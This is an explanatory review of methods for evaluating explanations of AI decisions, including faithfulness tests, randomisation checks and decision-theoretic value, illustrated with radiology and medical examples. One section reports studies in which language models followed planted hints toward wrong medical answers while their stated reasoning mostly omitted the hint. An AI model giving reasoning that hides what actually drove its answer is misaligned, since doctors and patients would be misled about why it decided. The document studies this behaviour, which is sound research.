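# Evaluating explanations of AI decisions in medicine, defence and industry: do they help operators and affected people?

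## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and whom it should help

An explanation of an AI decision is information, given with a system's output, about why the system produced it. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace it to the 1970s, when researchers tried to make expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, comprehensible to their users. Interest returned around 2016 because deep neural networks had become accurate but opaque, new European data protection law had made explanation a legal matter, and manufacturers wanted to put AI into products that need a safety certificate.

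Suppose a hospital runs a neural network over its chest radiographs. The network gives one radiograph a score of 0.82 for a suspicious nodule, which is above the threshold for flagging it. A radiologist must then decide whether to recommend a biopsy, which is invasive and carries risks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses nearly the same decision as its running example.

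The radiologist is the operator here, the person who uses the AI output to decide or act. She wants to know where in the film the network found its evidence, and whether it tends to make mistakes on films like this one. The patient is the affected person, the one about whom the decision is made. He wants to know why anyone proposes to put a needle in his chest, how much the network's output counted, and what he could say against it. He is unlikely to care which pixels the network used. Much of what he learns will come from the radiologist, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, points out that a clinician who does not know what an output is based on cannot adequately communicate the decision. The hospital's managers care more about whether the network works on their scanners and patients, and whether using it is lawful, than about this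 particular film. A regulator who investigates a missed cancer two years later needs records that show what happened and who is responsible for it.

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) used more than 100 publications to map what five groups want from explainable AI. Users want systems they can work with and trust to the right degree; affected parties want fairness and informed consent; organisations that deploy a system want acceptance and legal compliance; regulators want accountability; and developers want to find bugs. Most of the publications claimed that explanations meet these demands without testing the claim. Developers have had the most attention. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a systematic review of systems that analyse patients' voices, found that every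 included study produced explanations for a highly technical audience, and none considered how clinicians, patients or regulators would read them.

### The forms an explanation takes

Researchers distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover how the system works in general. The radiologist and the patient mostly need local explanations. A hospital choosing a product needs something closer to a user's manual that states the system's purpose, training data, accuracy and known limits.

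Feature attribution is the most common local form. It scores how much each input (a lab value, a word, an image region) contributed to the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map. In the radiograph case, a red patch over the upper right lung marks the pixels that raised the score most. The two main approaches are perturbation and saliency methods. Perturbation methods such as LIME use only the network's inputs and outputs. They repeatedly hide or alter parts of the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model to those records. Beaudouin and colleagues warn that this amounts to an educated guess, with no guarantee that the simple model matches what the network does. Saliency methods use the network's internal calculations to measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

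A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, without the 9 mm opacity in the upper right lung, the score would have been 0.10 and the network would not have flagged the film. Counterfactuals suit affected people best when they concern something the person can change, such as a loan applicant's income. The patient cannot remove his nodule, but a counterfactual about something nobody can change may still expose a fault. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example "What would happen if I were male?", a question that can reveal discrimination. In radiology, a comparable fault would be a score that drops when the same chest is imaged by a different scanner.

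Explanation by similar examples presents other cases alongside the current one. For example, it might show three earlier films that the network treats as close to this one and report that biopsy confirmed cancer in two of them. For chest radiographs, Guo and colleagues generate two versions, the closest film that the network gives the same label and the closest that it gives a different label. They call the second a counterfactual example, which can be confusing because it is another patient's film, not an altered copy of this patient's.

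The newest form, the chain-of-thought explanation, is step-by-step reasoning in words that a language model gives for its answer. For example, a model might write, "There is an opacity in the upper right lung, its margin is irregular, and last year's film does not show it, so a biopsy is advisable." A patient could read this form more easily than the other three, but it also raises most sharply the question of whether the words have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

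### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

If the heat map highlights the nodule, the radiologist will find it convincing, but the network may not have relied on the nodule, and seeing the map may not improve her diagnosis. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a stated task or outcome for a stated person, so the same heat map can help the radiologist without helping the patient. The central problem in evaluating explanations is that showing an explanation has one of these properties does not show that it has the others.

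It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to sound like them, but nothing ties its sentences to the workings of the model it is supposed to explain. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured the gap between plausibility and faithfulness in image classifiers. They built synthetic pictures of clothing and planted shortcuts in them, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to accompany a given label. Then they trained networks to produce attributions that matched the outline of the garment. Agreement with the outline rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy, which tested whether the networks had stopped relying on the shortcut, rose by 1.6 points at most, and more plausible explanations did not reliably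 score higher on faithfulness. Radiographs have corner markers too, so it is risky to judge heat maps by medical sense alone, as *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024) does in holding that a good one should pinpoint the disease and the extent of its spread. If a network relied on the corner marker, a faithful heat map would highlight the marker and fail that standard.

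An explanation can also help while being false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they perform better, even though every highlight misdescribes what the model did. They improve because the type of highlight correlates with whether the answer is right, and any such correlation will produce a gain in a user study.

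There is also experimental evidence that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the internals of a simple model that valued apartments, which is as faithful as an explanation can be. These participants were less likely than others to correct the model when it made a sizable mistake, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2021) compared attribution methods across three realistic scenarios and found that a standard faithfulness score was a poor predictor of which methods helped people. If anything, the relation was weakly negative. A handful of methods on three datasets is too little evidence to conclude that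 faithfulness does harm, but it is enough to rule out using the score as a stand-in for usefulness.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on language models, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to act on. Users in the punctuation example do benefit from acting on false explanations, but only while the silly highlights correlate with wrong answers. If the system is used on new material, those highlights may start to appear on right answers, and users would have no way of knowing that the pattern had changed. Some people also need the truth about the model for its own sake. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation of it. Because the judge takes the explanation for the model's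 actual reasoning, they suggest that plausible and unfaithful may be the worst combination. Similarly, a patient who used an unfaithful explanation to challenge a decision would be arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

Language models make the problem acute because their explanations are fluent. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and argues that language models' own explanations pass this test. Predicting the model is one kind of usefulness, but a radiologist who could do it perfectly would still have to determine whether the patient has cancer.

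### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluation usually starts from a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one, and they sorted evaluations into three levels by cost and realism.

The least demanding level involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and treats it as a proxy for quality. At the middle level, people, often without special training, do simplified tasks. They choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses. Their baseline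 is how much an explanation written by a human expert would have helped.

For the radiograph, these levels correspond to a computed score for the heat map, an online test in which lay people guess what the network will flag, and a reading session in which radiologists decide on biopsies. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant results at one level to inform the others, and listed the links between levels as open problems. At least one link now looks weak. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) draw on a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others to argue that how well people guess a system's outputs does little to predict their success on real tasks. A person can learn to predict the network's outputs, including the wrong ones, without learning when they are likely to be wrong, which is what a radiologist needs to know.

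### Starting from context

The quality of an evaluation depends on whom it studies as well as how realistic it is. An experiment with real radiologists reading real films is at the top of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale, but it may show nothing about whether the explanations help patients. In 2020, Beaudouin and colleagues, a group of engineers, economists and lawyers at the engineering school Télécom Paris, proposed a three-step method that first establishes who the explanation is for.

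The first step is to describe the context: who receives the explanation, with what expertise and how much time; what harm the system could do; which laws and rights apply; and whether the system needs explanations to operate, for example to obtain a safety certificate. Their example is a partly self-driving car that fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not seen the cyclist and she must take over. The engineer who investigates a crash needs a detailed record of every subsystem, which would hinder the driver. This step can also show that an explanation is unnecessary. An expert radiologist, they suggest, may recognise unaided when an image-analysis tool is likely to make errors.

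In the second step, the evaluator examines the technical tools. The main choice is between methods that explain a finished model, such as heat maps, and designs that build explanation in, for instance by training a network to compare parts of an image with stored prototypes. In the third step, the evaluator decides how much global and local explanation to provide by weighing benefits against costs and looking for the option with the greatest net benefit to society. The authors list seven kinds of cost. In the radiograph case, this step would settle how much detail about each reading the hospital should log, and how long it should keep the logs, among other questions.

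The method is good at stopping people from building an explanation before they know whom it is for. Its weak point is how it estimates benefits. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that many benefits are hard to measure and propose scoring them by judgement, with potential benefit rising as potential harm rises. But high stakes show only that an explanation would be valuable if it worked. Whether a given heat map works has to be tested, and a hospital that scored its benefit "high" because cancer is serious would be assuming that it does.

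Ergonomics, law and economics each make that question more specific. Specialists in ergonomics, the study of how people work with equipment, ask what the operator understands and does. In *Identifying the 'right' level of explainability*, Maxwell and Bertrand distinguish misuse, where people trust a system too much and miss its errors, from disuse, where they reject correct advice. The corresponding terms for AI advice are over-reliance and under-reliance. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lawyers ask whether the explanation lets the affected person understand a decision and contest it (challenge it and have someone reconsider it), and whether it lets a court check the decision for discrimination. Economists ask what the explanation is worth. Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves decisions,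 and one of their measures is the causal effect of giving it to human decision-makers.

To measure the causal effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare cases with and without it. In a randomised comparison, they assign the explanation to participants or cases by chance, so that the groups differ systematically in nothing else. The comparison group should be an AI-only condition, in which people see the AI output without an explanation; otherwise researchers would mistake the benefit of the advice for a benefit of the explanation. A standardised effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results scatter. Dividing by it makes studies with different scales comparable. If radiologists judge an average of 84 percent of films correctly with heat maps and 80 percent without, and individual scores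 have a standard deviation of 8 points, the effect size is 0.5. Researchers usually also report a confidence interval for the effect size, a range of values compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the study has not established that the explanation made any difference.

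## Technical tests of faithfulness, and what they cannot show

A hospital can test whether a heat map accurately describes its network before involving any radiologists, using only the network and a set of X-ray images. It can delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. It can scramble the network's weights and check whether the explanation changes. Or it can build a known cause into the training data and check whether the explanation identifies it.

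### Deleting inputs

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, deleting the top one should change the output more than deleting a lower one. An invented score is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a hospital predicts whether patients will deteriorate from three blood tests, and measures each in standard deviations above the healthy average:

score = 3 × lactate + 2 × creatinine + 1 × urea

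A patient has a lactate of 1, a creatinine of 2 and a urea of 2, which contribute 3, 4 and 2 points to his score of 9. The tester deletes an input by setting it to 0, the healthy average. One explanation ranks creatinine first, then lactate, then urea. Deleting the inputs in that order lowers the score from 9 to 5, then 2, then 0. Another explanation ranks lactate first, then creatinine, then urea, and deleting them in that order lowers the score from 9 to 6, then 2, then 0. The first ranking does better on the test because it makes the score fall faster.

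This test is less reliable when inputs are correlated. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so suppose the two values are always equal in this hospital's data. No patient then has a creatinine of 0 and a urea of 2. The formula still works for these values, but a neural network has never trained on such a combination, and its output may change because the combination is unfamiliar, not because creatinine is missing. Blacking out a square of a radiograph carries the same risk.

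The tester can avoid impossible patients by filling the gap with the value that the other inputs predict. When she deletes creatinine, she fills in 2 because urea is 2, and the score stays at 9. Deleting urea has no effect either. Deleting lactate still lowers the score by 3 points if lactate is unrelated to the other two. The test therefore ranks lactate first and assigns no importance to the two inputs that supply 6 of the 9 points. Deleting both kidney values together would reveal their 6 points, but the tester has to know which inputs are related.

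Data from this hospital's patients cannot settle the matter, because the formula 3 × lactate + 3 × creatinine, which ignores urea, gives every one of them the same score as the original. Under this formula, however, the correct explanation of our patient's score of 9 is different, because creatinine contributes 6 points and urea none. The difference would matter in practice if the laboratory stopped measuring urea, which only the original formula uses.

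### Why two methods explain one prediction differently

Both rankings above come from methods in common use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the definitions. The gradient is the change in output per small change in each input, which for a linear score is the weight. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline that the analyst chooses, averages the gradient along the path from there to the input, and multiplies that average by the input's difference from the baseline. For a linear score, this equals weight × (value − baseline).

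| | Lactate | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's value | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, healthy baseline (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, typical kidney patient as baseline (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

All four explanations are correct. The gradient shows which value would change the score most if it rose by one unit. Gradient × input shows why this patient scores higher than a healthy person, and the last row shows why he scores higher than other kidney patients. A doctor who sees "creatinine" from one product and "lactate" from another may think one product is broken, when the two use different comparisons.

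With a neural network, approximation adds to the disagreement. Methods such as LIME use random samples of altered inputs, so two runs of the same method can differ. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) suggest that using several methods can expose errors, but they note that there is no established way to proceed when the methods conflict. They add that tests of explanations can also contradict each other. For example, the deletion test above favoured gradient × input because both compare each value with 0. A test that raised each value by one unit would have favoured the gradient.

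### Randomising the model

In 2018, researchers often judged heat maps by how sensible they looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that does not rely on that judgement. They computed maps for a trained image network, then replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, recomputing the maps at each step until no learned weights remained. A map that still looks the same at the end cannot depend on what the network learned, so it cannot help anyone find a fault in it.

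Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should, and so did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, barely changed, and neither did its combination with GradCAM. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird tends to show up whatever the network computes.

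In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a heat map stayed the same after a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, they point out, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis. They also ran an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without using a network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. A map that clearly outlines a nodule may therefore show little more than the edges in the scan.

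Neither passing nor failing the check is conclusive. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods which failed it had done well on other measures. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the images, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version. Passing proves little because the check only requires an explanation to change when the model's weights change, and random noise computed from the weights would do the same. Developers still run the check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a new type of image network, but it is best used to reject methods.

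### Planting a known cause

Heat maps are hard to test mainly because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers can solve this by planting a cause in the image, so that they know what the map should highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same picture, the correct map highlights the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, so a method that picks out whatever is conspicuous must fail on one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both found the right object. Dembinsky and colleagues hid coloured squares in pictures of clothing for a similar purpose.

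Guo and colleagues tested whether a reader could find a cause they had planted in language models. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on comments without toxicity. The explanations described the internal features most active on a given text. Another language model, standing in for a human auditor, used them to judge which training the model had received. Showing it one feature did not improve its judgements. Showing it five raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, although three already carried nearly all the available information. A reader can therefore miss the planted cause even when the explanation contains it.

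Planted causes are usually simple, and the tester knows where to look. A method that finds a coloured square may still miss a faint difference between two scanners, the kind of cause hospitals have most reason to worry about.

### Language models' stated reasoning

Researchers apply the same tests to chain-of-thought explanations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer. In a case about a newborn, one model cited facial malformations and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the malformations did not.

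The three quarters of stated reasons whose removal changed nothing may still have influenced the answers, and the blood-test score shows how. Suppose the hospital flags every patient who scores 4 or more. Deleting any one test leaves our patient at 5, 6 or 7, so he is still flagged. By this criterion none of the three tests matters, though together they make up the whole score. An easy exam question may also contain several findings that are each enough for the right answer. That could explain why removals changed 21 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones, a difference that Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts.

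The figure may also be too high, because some of the answers that changed after a deletion would probably have changed after any edit. The researchers also reworded the questions without changing their clinical content. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer about as often as deletion did, or more often. For the weakest model, the rates were 51 percent for rewording and 28 percent for deletion.

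Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical questions. Removing a step of the stated reasoning from the question changed the answer about 10 percent of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the closest thing so far to a faithfulness test for clinical reasoning. It argues for scoring faithfulness separately from correctness and completeness, because a complete explanation can accompany a correct answer without having caused it. The objection about redundant findings applies here too.

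Adding a known cause to the question gives cleaner evidence. If a model answers B, and then answers D once the question includes a hint that D is correct, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Afolabi and colleagues found that when the hint favoured a wrong answer, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chose that answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A doctor who types her own suspicion into the question could therefore get it back with a list of medical reasons, and mistake this for a second opinion.

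Models vary widely in how often they disclose hints that influenced their answers. In a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended their method to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the working mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did, so a hospital that displays only the answer would hide most of the disclosures. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures are approximate.

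*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Texts that led to opposite answers were 96 percent as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer. Similar wording is a crude measure, since one "not" can reverse an argument, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning determines the answer.

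The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave a more favourable result. A second model read the first model's explanation of one case, such as a heart-disease prediction, and then predicted its answer on a similar case. The explanations helped for every model tested, and they carried information that an outside observer could not supply. This is compatible with the hint results, because an explanation that cites cholesterol may help predict the answer for the next patient and still omit the hint that swayed the answer for this one. The prediction test detects whether an explanation contains anything true about the model, but not the omissions that the hint tests detect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same kind of prediction as a measure of usefulness, and tests people as well as language models.

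### Random highlights that helped

None of these tests measures whether anyone decides better. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, had online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had about 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The AI was a linear model that classified 87 percent of reviews correctly. In one condition, participants saw the model's prediction and the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in darker or lighter blue. In another, they saw the prediction with ten random words highlighted instead.

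The random highlights contain no information about the model. Yet when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they estimated that these highlights raised accuracy by 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10), compared with 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) for the computed highlights. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised accuracy by 0.08.

These gains appear to be relative to people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation. They would mean little if the comparison group had seen no verdict. The group that Lai and Tan call "control" saw only the review and judged 51.1 percent correctly, which is close to chance. People who saw the verdict without an explanation got 61.9 percent right, and those who also saw computed highlights got 72.5 percent. The 10.6-point difference between these last two groups matches the reanalysis, while the difference between the highlights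 group and the control group is 21.4 points.

The likely reason is that highlights of either kind made people follow the AI more. Participants agreed with it on 78.7 percent of reviews when they saw computed highlights and 73.4 percent when they saw random ones. The AI was right on 87 percent of reviews. People who followed it 78.7 percent of the time, with no idea when it was wrong, would be right on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71 percent, of reviews. Participants were actually right on 72.5 percent. Almost all of the benefit can therefore come from deferring more often to an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Computed highlights raised agreement significantly more than random ones, so their content had some effect, but it did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. Participants followed right verdicts more than wrong ones in both conditions, but the difference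 was statistically significant only with random highlights.

Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them at least as much as any explanation. Those who saw the verdict and were told the AI was about 87 percent accurate got 74.6 percent right. Even those falsely told it was 50 percent accurate did better than those who saw only the verdict.

### Whether usefulness requires faithfulness

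Guo and colleagues cite the view that properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. The evidence supports the same conclusion about usefulness. Random highlights raised average accuracy, so an explanation need not be faithful to be useful, at least on a task where the AI far outperforms people. The apartment-pricing experiment shows that faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation useful.

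But an average can hide harm. Suppose the review-checker moves to a new website and its accuracy falls to 40 percent. People who still followed it 78.7 percent of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would judge about 44 percent of reviews correctly, and would do better to ignore it. A faithful explanation could warn them, for instance by showing that the model was relying on the name of a city, but random highlights could not, because they don't depend on what the model is doing. Lai and Tan's results don't show that people would notice such a warning, so an evaluation needs to report separately what happens when the AI is wrong.

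Faithfulness matters most when the question is about the model itself. A participant in the hotel experiment wanted to know whether a review was fake, so anything that pushed her towards the right answer was useful. But an engineer who suspects that a network is using the corner markers on radiographs needs to know what the network is doing. A heat map that does not depend on the network can point to the markers only by luck. An auditor looking for bias in a model's training has the same need as the engineer.

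Someone who wants to challenge a decision also needs a faithful explanation. Fresz and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant he would have got the loan had he worked for at least five years. If that is true, he can check the bank's record of his employment, or wait and apply again, but if it is merely plausible, he may wait the five years and be refused again. After reviewing European company law, data protection, product safety and liability, they conclude that current explanation methods do not fully meet the legal requirements, especially that an explanation be correct and indicate how far it can be trusted.

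## What economics offers: the value and cost of an explanation

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it optimally. The value is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore a signal that doesn't help. Real people may give a signal too much or too little weight, so they may gain less, or even do worse than they would without it. Guo and colleagues apply this idea to explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*.

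### The biopsy decision

The evaluator first specifies the decision. The state is the unknown fact that matters, here whether the patient has the disease. The actions are to do a biopsy or not. The utility function scores each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. The signal is whatever the radiologist sees before she decides, such as the film, the network's output and a heat map. The evaluator also needs to know how often each signal accompanies the disease.

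Suppose the films divide patients into two equal groups, one with a 70 percent risk of disease and one with a 10 percent risk. A radiologist who knew only the average risk, 40 percent, would score 0.40 by sending everyone for a biopsy and 0.50 by sending nobody. The better score, 0.50, is the rational baseline. An ideal reasoner who could read the films perfectly would send only the high-risk group, scoring 0.70 on that group and 0.50 on the other, for an average of 0.60. This average is the rational benchmark, and nobody with the same information can beat it on average. The value of the films is the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.10.

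Real radiologists usually score in between. Suppose that with the network's output alone they biopsy 80 percent of the high-risk group and 20 percent of the low-risk group. Their score on the high-risk group is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Suppose also that when they are given a heat map, they biopsy 90 percent of the high-risk group and 10 percent of the low-risk group.

| | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Average |
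|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Radiologists without the heat map | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Radiologists with the heat map | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Ideal reasoner (benchmark) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The heat map adds 0.03, which is half of the 0.06 that an explanation could have added at most here.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the inputs and the prediction scores the same with an explanation as without one. She can't do worse with it, because she can ignore it. She can't do better either, because the software computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. Write X for the inputs, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation. Once X and Ŷ are fixed, Z is fixed too, so

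P(disease | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(disease | X, Ŷ)

and the best action stays the same. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, don't escape the argument, because their randomness has nothing to do with the patient. Nor does the prediction itself: a reasoner who has all the network's inputs, and knows how every pattern in them relates to disease, does not need the network.

Anyone who shows a radiologist a heat map is therefore assuming that she falls short of this ideal. That is a safe assumption, but she can fall short in different ways. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of person who perceives a degraded version of the evidence. She may overlook a faint opacity, which a heat map makes easier to find. Another kind judges the risk correctly but chooses badly. An explanation may also help the radiologist estimate whether the network is right, for instance if she checks whether the heat map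 highlights the areas she would have looked at herself. Someone who knows nothing about either radiographs or the network cannot use a heat map in these ways. She would need an explanation that states how likely the output is to be correct.

The proof applies only to someone who has the inputs and the prediction. A rejected loan applicant often has neither, so even a perfectly rational applicant can learn something new from an explanation, such as that the bank recorded his income wrongly. So can an operator whose system uses data she can't see. In this respect, the case for explaining a decision to the affected person is stronger than for explaining it to the operator, as long as the explanation is true.

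### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. In the formulas below, R is the score of an ideal reasoner who has only the information in brackets. X stands for the inputs, ∅ for no information beyond the average risk, and A for the choices people make without the explanation. B is the average score of real people.

| Value | Formula | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
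| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | B(with explanation) − B(without) | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision and the inputs. A hospital can therefore estimate it before designing a heat map, and need not design one if the value is close to zero. To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal reasoner would do with only the explanation. If a heat map lights up for 90 percent of high-risk patients and 30 percent of low-risk ones, patients with a lit-up map have a 55 percent risk. The ideal reasoner would biopsy them and score 0.53 overall. The map alone supplies 0.03 of the 0.10, and the other 0.07 has to come from the film.

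The human-complementary value excludes information that people already use. To calculate R(A), the evaluator imagines an ideal reasoner who sees the radiologists' choices but not the films. In the example, the patients chosen for biopsy have a 58 percent risk and the others 22 percent, so the reasoner would copy every choice and score 0.54, the same as the radiologists. The two scores can differ. If the radiologists confused the groups and biopsied only low-risk patients, they would score 0.30, but the ideal reasoner would reverse their choices and score 0.60. The complementary value would then be zero because the choices already contain all the information, yet the radiologists would still have a great deal to gain, so their actual score is worth reporting as well.

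This value also matters when a hospital chooses a network. One network may outscore another on a standard test by doing better on films that the radiologist already reads correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that what usually matters for AI assistance is the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's own information, not the AI's value alone.

The behavioural value, which researchers measure against an AI-only condition, can be negative, and it does not show why people fell short of the benchmark. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons: people may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it in the wrong cases.

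For example, suppose a radiologist and a network disagree on 100 films, the network is right on 70 of them, and the films contain enough evidence to tell which 70. A perfect judge would get all 100 right. The radiologist sides with the network on 50 films picked at random, so she gets 50 right. If she had sided with it on 50 films where it was right, she would have got 80 right. She loses 20 films by following the network too seldom and 30 by following it on the wrong ones. If she had always followed it, she would have got 70 right. Random highlights, which raised agreement with the AI in the hotel-review experiment, can reduce only the first kind of loss. To reduce the second, an explanation has to contain some information about when the AI is wrong.

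### Estimates from real data

Guo and colleagues estimated the theoretical and complementary values from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records and chest radiographs. They used blood tests for heart trouble as the truth about each patient, and inferred what a doctor would have decided from the radiology reports. Using the same utility scores as above, they found a theoretical value of about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline. Similar past cases carried more information than LIME or SHAP, another widely used attribution method, but every explanation carried far less information than the inputs.

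The complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the doctors' decisions contained almost no useful information on their own. This may be because a rule-based program inferred the decisions from reports that doctors had written for other purposes. The "biopsy" was hypothetical.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier set of experiments has a firmer basis, because real people made the decisions. In 2021, Bansal and others asked participants whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Participants saw a language model's answer and confidence, and some also saw highlighted words. The researchers tested highlights chosen by experts, highlights for the model's answer, highlights for both possible answers, and a version that switched between the last two. Guo and colleagues found that the highlights added almost nothing to the information already in people's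 own choices, except in the book-review version that explained only the model's answer.

The behavioural values were correspondingly small. They ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beer, where highlighting words for both answers reduced accuracy by 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.03). Even the exception gained only 0.01. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it, so the highlights could hardly have helped by giving them new information.

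Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this failure before the experiment. But they made the calculation afterwards, and explanations that add no new information can still help, as the random highlights in the hotel experiment did. People's own choices in that experiment captured only about a fifth of the available value, which left plenty to gain. Guo and colleagues recommend piloting a task without explanations first. This can show whether there is room for improvement, and it costs less than a full trial.

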